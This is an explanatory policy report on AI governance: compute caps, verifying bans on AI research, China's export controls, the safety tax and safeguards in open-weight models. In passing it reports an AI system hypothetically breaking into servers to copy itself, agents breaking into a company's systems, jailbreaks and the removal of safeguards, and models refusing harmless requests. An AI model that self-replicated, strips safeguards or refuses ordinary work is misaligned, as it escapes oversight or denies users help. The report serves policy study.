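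Scher lists 28 ways to verify a research ban or support compliance with it. Most of the practical ones suit established companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which are easy to find and generally obey the law. Full-time inspectors could work at these companies, as they have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. AI tools could scan the companies' code for new training methods and show the inspectors only the suspicious parts. The inspectors would still need to know that they had received all the code and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewing it.

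A secret government project is much harder to detect. Interviews may achieve little if an official from the researcher's own government is in the room, which the treaty would allow to prevent misconduct. Scientists have not shown that polygraphs screen people reliably. Researchers might also move to a country that refuses to cooperate, or work in a classified programme that foreign inspectors cannot visit.

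Scher therefore expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which offers them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But smaller projects have fewer people who might report them, and a handful of people exploring a new approach on ordinary computers could easily escape notice.

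Inspectors could make a secret discovery less useful even if they never found the people who made it. A group with a small hidden cluster would probably need a larger data centre to take full advantage of a new method. Inspectors at that data centre could stop any run that used a technique not on the treaty's approved list. This check would fail if the group had a large hidden data centre of its own.

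### Protecting methods and weights

Companies could make secret projects harder by keeping their methods and data to themselves. US law already treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, a rule known as "born secret". AI methods are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge that an employee can remember and take to another employer. Scher thinks secrecy would delay a hidden project at first, since open research may be several months behind the leading companies. But secrecy would give no continuing assurance that the project hadn't caught up.

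Model weights are at least too large for anyone to memorise. Companies can refuse to publish them and can improve their own security, though Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

A developer might also decide that a model was too dangerous to keep and delete it. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that other governments could not verify the deletion, even if the developer was telling the truth. Inspectors can watch someone destroy a chip and cross its serial number off a register, but they cannot count the copies of a file.

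Barnett calls verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem, partly because developers make many copies of a model during ordinary training. They put copies of the weights on different chips and repeatedly save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so each copy would fit on a portable drive. Even if inspectors had tamper-proof records of the whole training run, somebody might have extracted the weights by measuring the chips' physical signals, such as their power use, which would be easier for the developer than for an outside thief.

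Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to make sure nobody runs it. This is much harder than preventing its training, because a cluster large enough to run the model could easily fall below the treaty's 16-chip limit for unmonitored hardware. Barnett argues that governments should act before anyone trains such a model. This means stopping some training runs without knowing whether the resulting models would have been dangerous.

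### When AI does the research

Most controls on researchers assume the researchers are human. Inspectors can interview people, courts can imprison them, and some people will report a secret project because they think it is wrong. None of this works on an AI system, which its operators can copy as many times as their chips allow.

A secret AI project needs both expert staff and chips, but Scher points out that it will need only chips once AI can do AI research by itself. A government could then run the project with hardly any staff, leaving fewer people for foreign intelligence services to notice and fewer who might talk. In June 2026 Scher wrote that humans were still important to AI research but that leading companies were trying to automate it. He expected AI to be doing a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty took effect.

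Governments would then have to monitor the AI systems. They could require data centres to screen users' requests and models' outputs for signs of banned research. They could instead restrict chips to running approved models, but similar controls on digital films and music have a poor record. Both methods would need to cover nearly every chip cluster able to run a capable model, and users could disguise their requests.

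Another option is to prevent anyone from training models that can do AI research. Scher gives the example of limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring a low score on tests of AI research. But nobody can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, so a low score might only mean that the testers failed to bring out what it could do.

Inspectors would face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring automated AI researchers than to monitoring human ones. Chip controls could also remain effective if automated researchers still need large experiments to make progress. Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of compute would slow automated research.

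### China's proposed export controls

China has proposed legal controls on some AI knowledge, though its reasons differ from those behind the draft treaty. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), which proposes adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. These include technologies for large models, computing clusters, information processing and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Another 17 technologies concern biomedicine and solar power.

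Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that China would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or core government work. Writing for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) list AI that generates and mutates malicious code among the banned technologies in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities would be restricted. A ministry spokesperson told them that some of the listed technology could threaten national and common security if "non-state actors" or malicious groups obtained it.

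The rules would apply when a company moves restricted technology abroad, for instance by installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers. They would not apply when foreigners use the model through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministries would also exempt any technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Developers who wanted to open-source more technology could get an automatic licence almost as soon as they applied.

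Exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement until the revised list takes effect. Within a week, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a state-linked account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

These controls would do little to protect a cap on training. Chinese researchers could keep improving their methods at home, and anyone abroad could use whatever they had published. The ministry presents the open-source provisions as support for innovation and international exchange. The exemption for public work also means officials don't have to try to recall what people around the world already have, which would be impossible.

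The proposal would still make stricter controls easier to introduce later, because officials would learn about certain transfers in advance and have a licensing system they could tighten. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had talked with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

### The case for openness

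People who want to restrict AI research accept much of the case against doing so. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". Open publication lets scientists check and build on one another's results, and a ban would delay medical and other benefits along with the dangers. Scher and colleagues still support restrictions because they think a cap on compute cannot last if algorithms keep improving. They hope the restrictions would do negligible harm to other fields, but admit that the rules might have to be fairly broad within AI.

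This could be a particular problem for safety research, because the same work can make a model both safer and more capable. The 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues, which warned about the alignment tax, described a way to train models to follow instructions, and Barnett cites it as an example of algorithmic progress. Independent safety researchers also need to read about new methods and examine models' weights, which they cannot do if companies keep both secret.

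The treaty depends on safety research, since one possible condition for lifting its restrictions is that the alignment field has a years-long record of success. Scher and colleagues argue that a long halt would give the field time to mature. The technical body could make exceptions for safety testing, but safety researchers would need its permission for some of their most useful work and might not be free to publish the results.

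Free speech law is another obstacle, at least in the United States. The government can prohibit inventors from publishing patent applications that affect national security, and it treated encryption methods as military exports until 1996. But no court has settled whether it may declare privately generated information secret from the moment it is created. The question came up in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government sued to prevent publication but later dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. Advocates of AI research bans cite the nuclear secrecy rules as a precedent, but a court could find that a similar rule for AI violated the First Amendment.

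Even under a lawful system, a government that knows where AI researchers work, reads their code and approves their papers could use those powers against its critics. Scher warns of political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. He considers whistleblower programmes among the least risky measures, while some others would need extremely careful safeguards. Scher and colleagues suggest defining the powers narrowly, sharing control among several countries and being open about how officials use them.

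They also argue that continuing on the current path carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because only one to ten people might control the first superintelligent AI, which would give them unrivalled power. This argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and remain under somebody's control. Someone who doubts either point could reasonably see surveillance of scientists as the more immediate threat.

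## How long a compute cap can hold as training gets cheaper

The compute needed to train a dangerous model falls as methods improve. If it falls at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the amount needed after t years:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

C0 is the compute needed today to reach a given capability, and g is the factor by which training efficiency improves each year. If g is 3, a developer will need a third as much compute next year for the same capability, and a ninth as much the year after.

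Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and that someone has a hidden cluster of 16 H100s, the largest the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, those chips supply about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, or 1/500 of the amount required. The cluster becomes large enough when g^t reaches 500, which takes 5.7 years if g is 3, 2.7 years if g is 10 and 1.5 years if g is 60. Training would then take another year. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic, which would shorten these waits by three to ten months.

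A legal limit on training would start to fail even sooner. Barnett points out that a compute threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and if models below the threshold are not dangerous. In the example, the compute needed to train a dangerous model would fall below the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP after 4.2 years at g = 3, two years at g = 10 and just over one year at g = 60. A lower limit would let inspectors stop such runs in the data centres they monitor, but not in clusters they had never found.

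Searching for smaller clusters would not delay the danger much either. Reducing the largest hidden cluster from sixteen H100s to one would add 2.5 years at g = 3, 14 months at g = 10 and eight months at g = 60. Barnett thinks controlling compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer GPU could train a dangerous model.

The formula also shows why a treaty meant to last for decades would have to slow research as well as cap compute. At g = 3, sixteen H100s would still be too few to train a dangerous model after ten years only if training one today took more than 10^28 FLOP. At g = 10, it would have to take 2 × 10^33 FLOP, which would occupy all the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 for about 10,000 years.

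### Why estimates run from 3 to 60

The low estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that better pre-training methods halved the compute needed for a given performance every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). At the central estimate, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which later writers usually round to 3.

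Anson Ho, the lead author, has since become less confident in this result. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he says that the model treated all developers as equally skilled at any given time, which is clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that this assumption could have biased the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

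The high estimate comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025). Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks, then tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach each score level. That amount fell by between twofold and 30,000-fold a year, depending on the level, with a median of 16-fold. An average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most came to 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

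Results that vary this much are a reason to doubt the method. At one level, for instance, the trend began with xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. The gap arose because xAI had used a lot of compute, not because training had become ten times more efficient in a week. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

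His own best estimate is 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. Scher also made a testable prediction about DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model released in September 2025 that took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, nearly four times the draft treaty's limit. He expected someone to match its score a year later with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The commenter, who thought his methods unreliable, predicted 3 × 10^23. The sixteen H100s in the example could supply either amount within 18 months.

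The two studies also measure different things. Scher's figures are for catch-up, where developers reach a known capability with less compute than the first developer used. He distinguishes this from frontier progress, where better methods improve the most capable models. Ho and colleagues tried to measure how much better methods had increased the value of compute across the field. Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because later developers know the capability is achievable and can learn from the model that already has it.

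Distillation is training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. Distillation therefore lowers the compute needed for a dangerous model, but only if somebody has already trained a model with the dangerous capability. Ho notes that distillation doesn't give developers capabilities beyond those of the best existing models.

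The right value of g therefore depends partly on when the cap begins. If a company has already trained a dangerous model and others can use it, they can imitate it at the faster catch-up rate. If the cap has stopped everyone from training one, a hidden project has no such model to imitate, and the slower rate is a better guide. This is another reason to introduce a cap early, although the project could still learn from the weaker models that already exist.

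### Data and scale

Ho's best guess for g is 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. He includes post-training, the further training that turns a pre-trained model into a finished product, which his 2024 study left out. Other estimates are lower. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Comparing two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute, GPT-3 and the much later gpt-oss-20b, suggests a value between 2 and 5.

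Ho finds even his own guess hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would mean training had become about a million times more efficient, but their designs don't look different enough to account for that. He thinks much of the gain came from better data, since developers now filter their training text heavily and use other models to write some of it.

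The size of training runs may explain much of the rest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without some of the period's main innovations (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Most of the innovations individually improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Even with generous allowances for better data and other improvements they could not test, the total gain was less than 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

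Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grew with compute. Ho reads their results as showing that the transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. When the researchers extended the trend to about 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, they could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Most of it came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. This is a long extrapolation, because their LSTM experiments all used less than 10^17 FLOP.

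If they are right, people with little compute gain less from new methods than the formula implies. The researchers estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress raised efficiency only about twentyfold, less than the improvement in chips. But the hidden cluster in the example supplies about fifteen times as much compute in a year as the typical notable model used in 2023, so its owner would get the full benefit of the transformer. The dependence on scale would help the cap hold only against new methods that need even larger runs.

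*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a later analysis by Gundlach, estimated progress at 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. The table shows how much the choice of estimate changes the example.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly gain (g) | Wait until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Methods, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 | 13 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Methods at the scale of notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 8.4 years |
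| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 6.3 years |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, including better data | 10 | 2.7 years |
| Scher (median) | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 | 2.2 years |
| Scher (weighted average) | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 57 | 1.5 years |

Estimates that include better data and post-training are probably the most relevant to a hidden project, since it could use both, but they are also the least certain. Ho's range of 2 to 50 corresponds to a wait of from nine years to 19 months, so a government could not safely plan around the middle of that range.

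### Cheaper chips, scattered clusters and longer thinking

Cheaper chips increase the compute that somebody can afford to gather in secret, though they don't reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites research showing that the GPUs used for machine learning double in performance per dollar about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. For a builder limited by money rather than by the number of chips, this growth multiplies g by 1.4, so a g of 3 becomes 4.2 and the wait in the example falls from 5.7 years to 4.3.

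In his 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin, Heim did a similar calculation for GPT-4, which had reportedly cost about $100 million. He estimated that in seven or eight years an equivalent model would cost $100,000 to train. The estimate assumed that algorithms would become twice as efficient each year, as they had in image recognition. He thought it would probably take longer in practice, partly because companies had stopped publishing their methods. The memory on each chip was also growing more slowly than its speed, so a developer would need many chips just to hold a large model.

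Scher's data suggest that Heim was too cautious. The compute needed to train a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025, or about 150-fold in total. If that rate continued and chips kept getting cheaper, the cost would fall a thousandfold in less than three years.

Another threat is distributed training, in which a builder trains one model across several clusters. Governments would then have to account for the combined compute of all the hidden clusters, not just the largest. If fifty clusters of 16 H100s lost nothing to slow connections, they would cut the wait from 5.7 years to 2.1 at g = 3 and from 2.7 years to one at g = 10. Barnett suggests a limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough to prevent this. Otherwise governments could search for even smaller clusters, which would be more intrusive, or ask internet providers to look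 for suspicious data transfers, which a skilled builder might disguise.

Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, which researchers call inference scaling. A model that is harmless when it answers at once might be dangerous after hours of work, so a smaller training run could be enough to produce a dangerous system. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional models to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so the size of a training run no longer reliably indicates which model is more capable.

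Barnett says that governments might have to monitor inference as a result. They might avoid this if a model needed so much compute to become dangerous that only large, monitored clusters could supply it. The low cost of simulated cyberattacks gives some reason to doubt that it would. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute let models work at length on breaking into a simulated company network. A full attempt cost about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through, clearly for reasons other than cost.

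### Why the largest developers see new dangers first

Pilz and colleagues agree that training gets cheaper, but think that controlling the largest clusters can still be useful. Cheaper training lets more people afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Cheaper training also has a performance effect, because the same budget buys a better model. The largest developers benefit from this too, so they can move further ahead while others reach the level those developers have left behind.

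The paper illustrates this with a large AI company, a smaller firm and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first, none can train a model with a particular dangerous capability. As training gets cheaper, the large company reaches it first, then the smaller firm and finally the individual. By then the large company has a much better model. A government that watches the large company could learn of the danger early and prepare before the others catch up.

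In practice budgets grow, and the largest developers have increased theirs much faster than everyone else. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled in the third quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, as much compute as 125,000 clusters of sixteen H100s.

There are some exceptions. A developer may not notice a dangerous capability until after releasing the model, so early warning depends on thorough testing. Some dangerous models may also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same period. Similar tools could help somebody design a biological weapon, and a small laboratory might build such a tool before any large company did. The leaders can also lose their advantage if performance reaches a ceiling, because others continue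 to catch up.

A strict cap creates this kind of ceiling by law. The draft treaty would normally limit legal developers to 10^24 FLOP per model, only five times what the hidden cluster in the example supplies in a year. This limit would matter if a hidden project succeeded in building a dangerous model, because legal developers might then have no better model to defend against it. The argument of Pilz and colleagues therefore supports monitoring the largest developers more than stopping them.

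### How much warning there is

The lag between open-weight models and the best closed models gives a rough idea of how long the leaders stay ahead. In October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag was around three months on average. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had averaged four months since January on its capabilities index.

The lag may be longer than these averages suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare their models for public tests, intentionally or not. The comparison also covers only closed models already available to users, so a government with access to unreleased ones might have more time.

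In cybersecurity, AISI found that the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but judged it significantly weaker than the best closed American models. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so the gap had not necessarily widened again.

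A few months may be enough to fix a serious flaw in widely used software, especially if the developer of the closed model reports it promptly, but it is very little time to pass a law or replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations.

These lags don't show how quickly a small hidden cluster could catch up, because the leading open-weight models come from companies with far more compute. But people who download such models may soon need very little hardware to run them. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer GPUs matched frontier performance within a year.

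Open release is therefore a more immediate problem for a compute cap than hidden training. Even at g = 60, the sixteen H100s in the example would not be enough until 18 months had passed, but an open-weight model might offer the same capability in three to seven months. A cap on every large developer would prevent this by stopping them from training such models, but if the cap applied only in some countries, the weights could still become available to download, whatever the value of g.

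### Defence after a cap fails

Heim told Wiblin that stopping access to dangerous capabilities forever would be "a really high burden". Both expected that once ordinary people could train dangerous models, the best protection would come from the better models that governments and large companies should still have. Wiblin imagined "sentinel AIs" that would watch the internet for signs of an attack and intervene before it did much harm.

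This is most plausible in cybersecurity, where a defender with a stronger model can look for flaws before attackers find them. Pilz and colleagues add that large developers have more chips, so they could run more copies of a model even if attackers had one just as good. Weaker models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

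But finding a flaw first does not protect anyone until the fix reaches their computer. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could use security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users to work out how to exploit the browser's flaws. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A critic of open release similarly told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

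Biological attacks may be much harder to defend against. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. They recommend that governments identify early which capabilities favour attackers and prepare ways to restrict their spread. Better defences would be a poor substitute for restricting these models.

Some of the systems built to enforce a cap would still be useful after the cap failed. Wiblin asked Heim about the possibility of an AI system breaking into servers to run more copies of itself. Heim thought data centres would have a good chance of noticing, because they already use most of their capacity and the intruder would have to displace customers' work. He also wanted them to have "a big red off switch", which few have an incentive to install because their customers pay for uninterrupted service.

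Wiblin's larger worry was that attacks and defences would happen too fast for people to follow, leaving them to watch and hope that the right side won. Heim was less sure of this and thought people might keep a bigger role in the defence. Both agreed that the prospect was more frightening than reassuring, even if it was the best option available.

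## When users and firms choose the safer system

Once dangerous AI becomes cheap to build, a cap on compute can no longer stop people from getting it. Incentives might still work, because someone who could easily get an unsafe system may choose a safe one if it costs less or is less likely to harm them.

### The buyer's decision

Suppose a firm is choosing between two AI systems that would be equally useful to it. It will be better off with the safe one if

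Ps + As < Pu + Au

Ps and Pu are the prices of the safe and unsafe systems. As and Au are their expected accident costs, meaning the chance of an accident multiplied by what it would cost the firm. The firm should therefore pay more for the safe system if the difference in price is less than the reduction in expected accident costs. If the safe system is less useful, the value of the lost work counts as part of its price.

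Suppose the unsafe system costs $100,000 a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing an accident that would cost the firm $2 million. The safe system costs $110,000 a year and cuts that chance to 0.2%. Including expected accident costs of $20,000 and $4,000, the unsafe system costs the firm $120,000 a year and the safe one $114,000. If the price of the safe system rose above $116,000, the firm would do better with the unsafe one.

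Now suppose the same accident would also cost other people $50 million. Switching to the safe system would save them an expected $400,000 a year, but the firm has no financial reason to care unless it would have to compensate them. Liability law can make it do so, but a firm with only $5 million cannot lose more than that. It would therefore pay at most $40,000 a year extra for the safe system, whether the accident cost other people $50 million or $50 billion.

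The law can also make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, which gives them a reason to charge more for unsafe systems or stop selling them. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, discusses strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless. He warns that it might not work, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business.

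Buyers also have to rely on their beliefs about accidents. If an unsafe system has not yet harmed anyone, a buyer may treat Au as zero and see no reason to pay more for a safer one.

### Better technology or a bigger budget

Developers face a similar choice when they decide which safeguards to build. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a simple model in which safeguards make a system less useful, and a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. The developer allocates this "safety budget" to the measures that reduce risk the most for the usefulness lost.

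Someone who wants safer AI can either improve the technology, so that developers get more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or persuade developers to accept a larger loss. Suppose a developer will give up 5% of a system's usefulness for safety, and its best safeguard uses all of that. If researchers reduce that loss to 2%, the developer can use the other 3% for other safeguards. If a large customer insists on more safety, the developer might accept a loss of 8%. These approaches are much the same as Christiano's two responses to the alignment tax.

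The model works well for a developer that takes the risks seriously but has to hurry because a rival is close behind. It can also work for a developer that worries less but will make concessions up to some limit. For instance, valuable employees might threaten to quit unless the company adopts certain safeguards. They would choose the safeguards they thought reduced risk with the least burden on the company, and could check from the inside that it had kept its word. New evidence of danger can also increase the budget by changing the developer's mind.

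Redwood Research thinks the model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs about what is safe. A developer that wants to satisfy the public, a regulator or an outside assessor will look for the cheapest way to do so, which may do little to reduce risk. Legislators who require particular safeguards have to choose them in advance, favour ones outsiders can check, and deal with company lobbyists who want to change the list. A bigger safety budget could then pay for "safety theater".

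In principle, governments could avoid this by limiting the total risk and letting each developer find the cheapest way to stay below the limit. The essay argues that this is unlikely to work in practice. It predicts that companies will impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover each year, which no regulator would knowingly accept, so an assessment that found the risk acceptable would almost certainly be wrong. Safety advocates may therefore do better to push for specific measures that are politically feasible and hard to fake.

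Customers can distort developers' choices in the same way. If customers judge safety by how many warnings a chatbot gives, developers have a reason to add warnings, whether or not the warnings make anyone safer.

### How much performance safety costs

Recent research suggests that some kinds of safety training now reduce performance only slightly. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's score on reasoning tasks after safety training. The researchers tested several training methods on a small open-weight model with about seven billion weights. Before safety training, the model averaged 65.5 out of 100 on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Five existing methods lowered this to between 60.0 and 63.5. The researchers' own method lowered it only to 64.8, and raised the model's average safety score from 44 to 93.

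Their method compares two sets of changes to the weights, one that would make the model safer and one that would make it better at reasoning. Where the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would damage reasoning. General scores rose slightly when the researchers applied the method to a smaller model and to one twice the size. On a much larger model with 671 billion weights, the score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

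These scores don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. The researchers also gave the seven-billion-weight model harmless questions, many of them written to look dangerous. It refused about 5% of them before safety training and 48% afterwards. Extra training on harmless questions reduced this to 22% but lowered the model's safety scores by a few points. Ordinary users ask fewer harmless questions that look dangerous, so they would see fewer refusals, but a customer gets none of the value of an answer when the model refuses.

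*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate AI safety, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews ways to reduce the loss of reasoning ability from safety training, such as not changing the weights that matter most for reasoning. It also cites evidence that training a model to reason better can make it less safe, so a developer may have to repeat the safety work whenever it improves a model.

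*Safety tax functions*, an essay on LessWrong, treats the safety tax as varying with a technology's capability. The tax might be a large one-time investment that gives developers a lasting solution, or it might continue as their systems become more powerful. Results from today's models cannot settle which is more likely, because the experiments mostly test whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model that passes might still be dangerous in other ways, for instance if it pursued goals of its own.

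### Keeping expensive safeguards for risky tasks

Some safeguards will probably remain expensive, such as having a separate, heavily tested model check every step of a task. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) argues that a company could reserve them for the small share of tasks that might lead to a catastrophe, probably less than 1%. The usual objection is that a company paying for these safeguards would lose its customers to one that didn't, but Gooen replies that this assumes the company uses them on everything.

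Suppose all tasks normally cost the same. If a share f of them instead costs m times as much, the total cost rises by a fraction f × (m − 1). For example, if 1% of tasks cost twenty times as much, the total rises by 19%.

| Share of tasks with expensive safeguards | Cost of each of these tasks | Rise in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 times normal | 10% |
| 1% | 20 times normal | 19% |
| 1% | 100 times normal | 99% |
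| 10% | 20 times normal | 190% |
| All | 20 times normal | 1,900% |

Many critical tasks would be easy to recognise. Gooen's examples are frontier model development and a large company's database migration. Companies could also organise their work so that the dangerous part is small, much as they let only a few trusted employees use the company bank account. Governments might require developers to leave certain decisions about AI development to specially vetted AI agents.

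Anthropic already uses a version of this idea against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Its earlier screening system raised compute costs by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at the company, acknowledges that this cost and the number of wrongly refused requests made the system less practical to deploy. The new system screens every exchange with a check that uses little compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more intensive check. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, it resists jailbreaks better than the old system, refuses fewer harmless requests and adds only about 1% to compute costs.

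Sorting mistakes could wipe out much of the saving. In the example where 1% of tasks are risky, suppose the sorting system catches all of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. Almost 3% of tasks would then cost twenty times as much, and the total would rise by 57% instead of 19%. Risky tasks that the system missed would not add to the cost, but they would go ahead with only the ordinary safeguards. A malicious user might also split a dangerous job into pieces that each look routine.

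Gooen accepts that the plan would fail if the risk were spread thinly across many tasks, but doesn't expect this to happen if developers make a decent effort to contain it. The plan also works only if whoever runs the model wants the safeguards. A hospital might pay a hundred times the usual price for an agent that would not damage its records, but a criminal running an open-weight model would not.

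### Making safe AI easy to get

People may also choose safe systems because those systems are easier to get. The simplest way for developers to make them so is to offer cheap hosted access, where customers use a model that runs on the developer's computers. The developer keeps the weights, so it can improve the safeguards at any time and cut off customers who misuse the model.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of hosted models per token, the small unit of text by which developers charge, fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The price of economy models halved roughly every 13 months. Flagship prices showed almost no steady decline, because flagship models that reason before answering cost far more than the others. Users who need the best performance therefore still pay a lot, while open-weight models a few months behind may cost much less.

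Lower prices may not persuade many customers to switch models. *State of AI* (2026) examined usage on OpenRouter, a service that offers many different models, and found that models that were 10% cheaper had only about 0.5–0.7% more use. This compares different models, so it doesn't show what would happen if one model's price fell, and the cheaper models may have been worse. But it gives some reason to doubt that a small subsidy for safe models would attract many customers, especially those with important work to do.

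Developers may also decide that their best models are too dangerous to sell widely. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public over safety concerns. Customers who want that level of performance then have no safe version to buy and may turn to the first developer to offer something similar.

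A more ambitious "safe by design" approach would change the chips and models themselves. Governments would guarantee everyone enough compute to train and run models for basic purposes. Many people and groups would own the chips, so no government or cloud company could cut anyone off. Compute governance would then lose one of the main advantages of rented compute, which is that the provider can cut off a user. The chips would have to block dangerous work by themselves, such as training a model on prohibited virology data, and nobody yet knows how to make them do this reliably.

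The same approach needs open-weight models with safeguards that survive modification. Ideally, removing the safeguards would take as much compute as training an equally capable model from scratch, so people could no longer use published weights to get around a cap on training. The approach also needs much more secure software and infrastructure, so that a model that escaped control could do less damage. Success in only one area could make things worse, since public compute without reliable safeguards would help more people build dangerous models.

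### How long safeguards in open models last

No open-weight model has safeguards that reliably survive modification. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including some with added defences, and found that none kept its safeguards once somebody could modify it. Separate programs that screen requests and answers do not solve the problem, because anyone with the weights can run the model without the screening.

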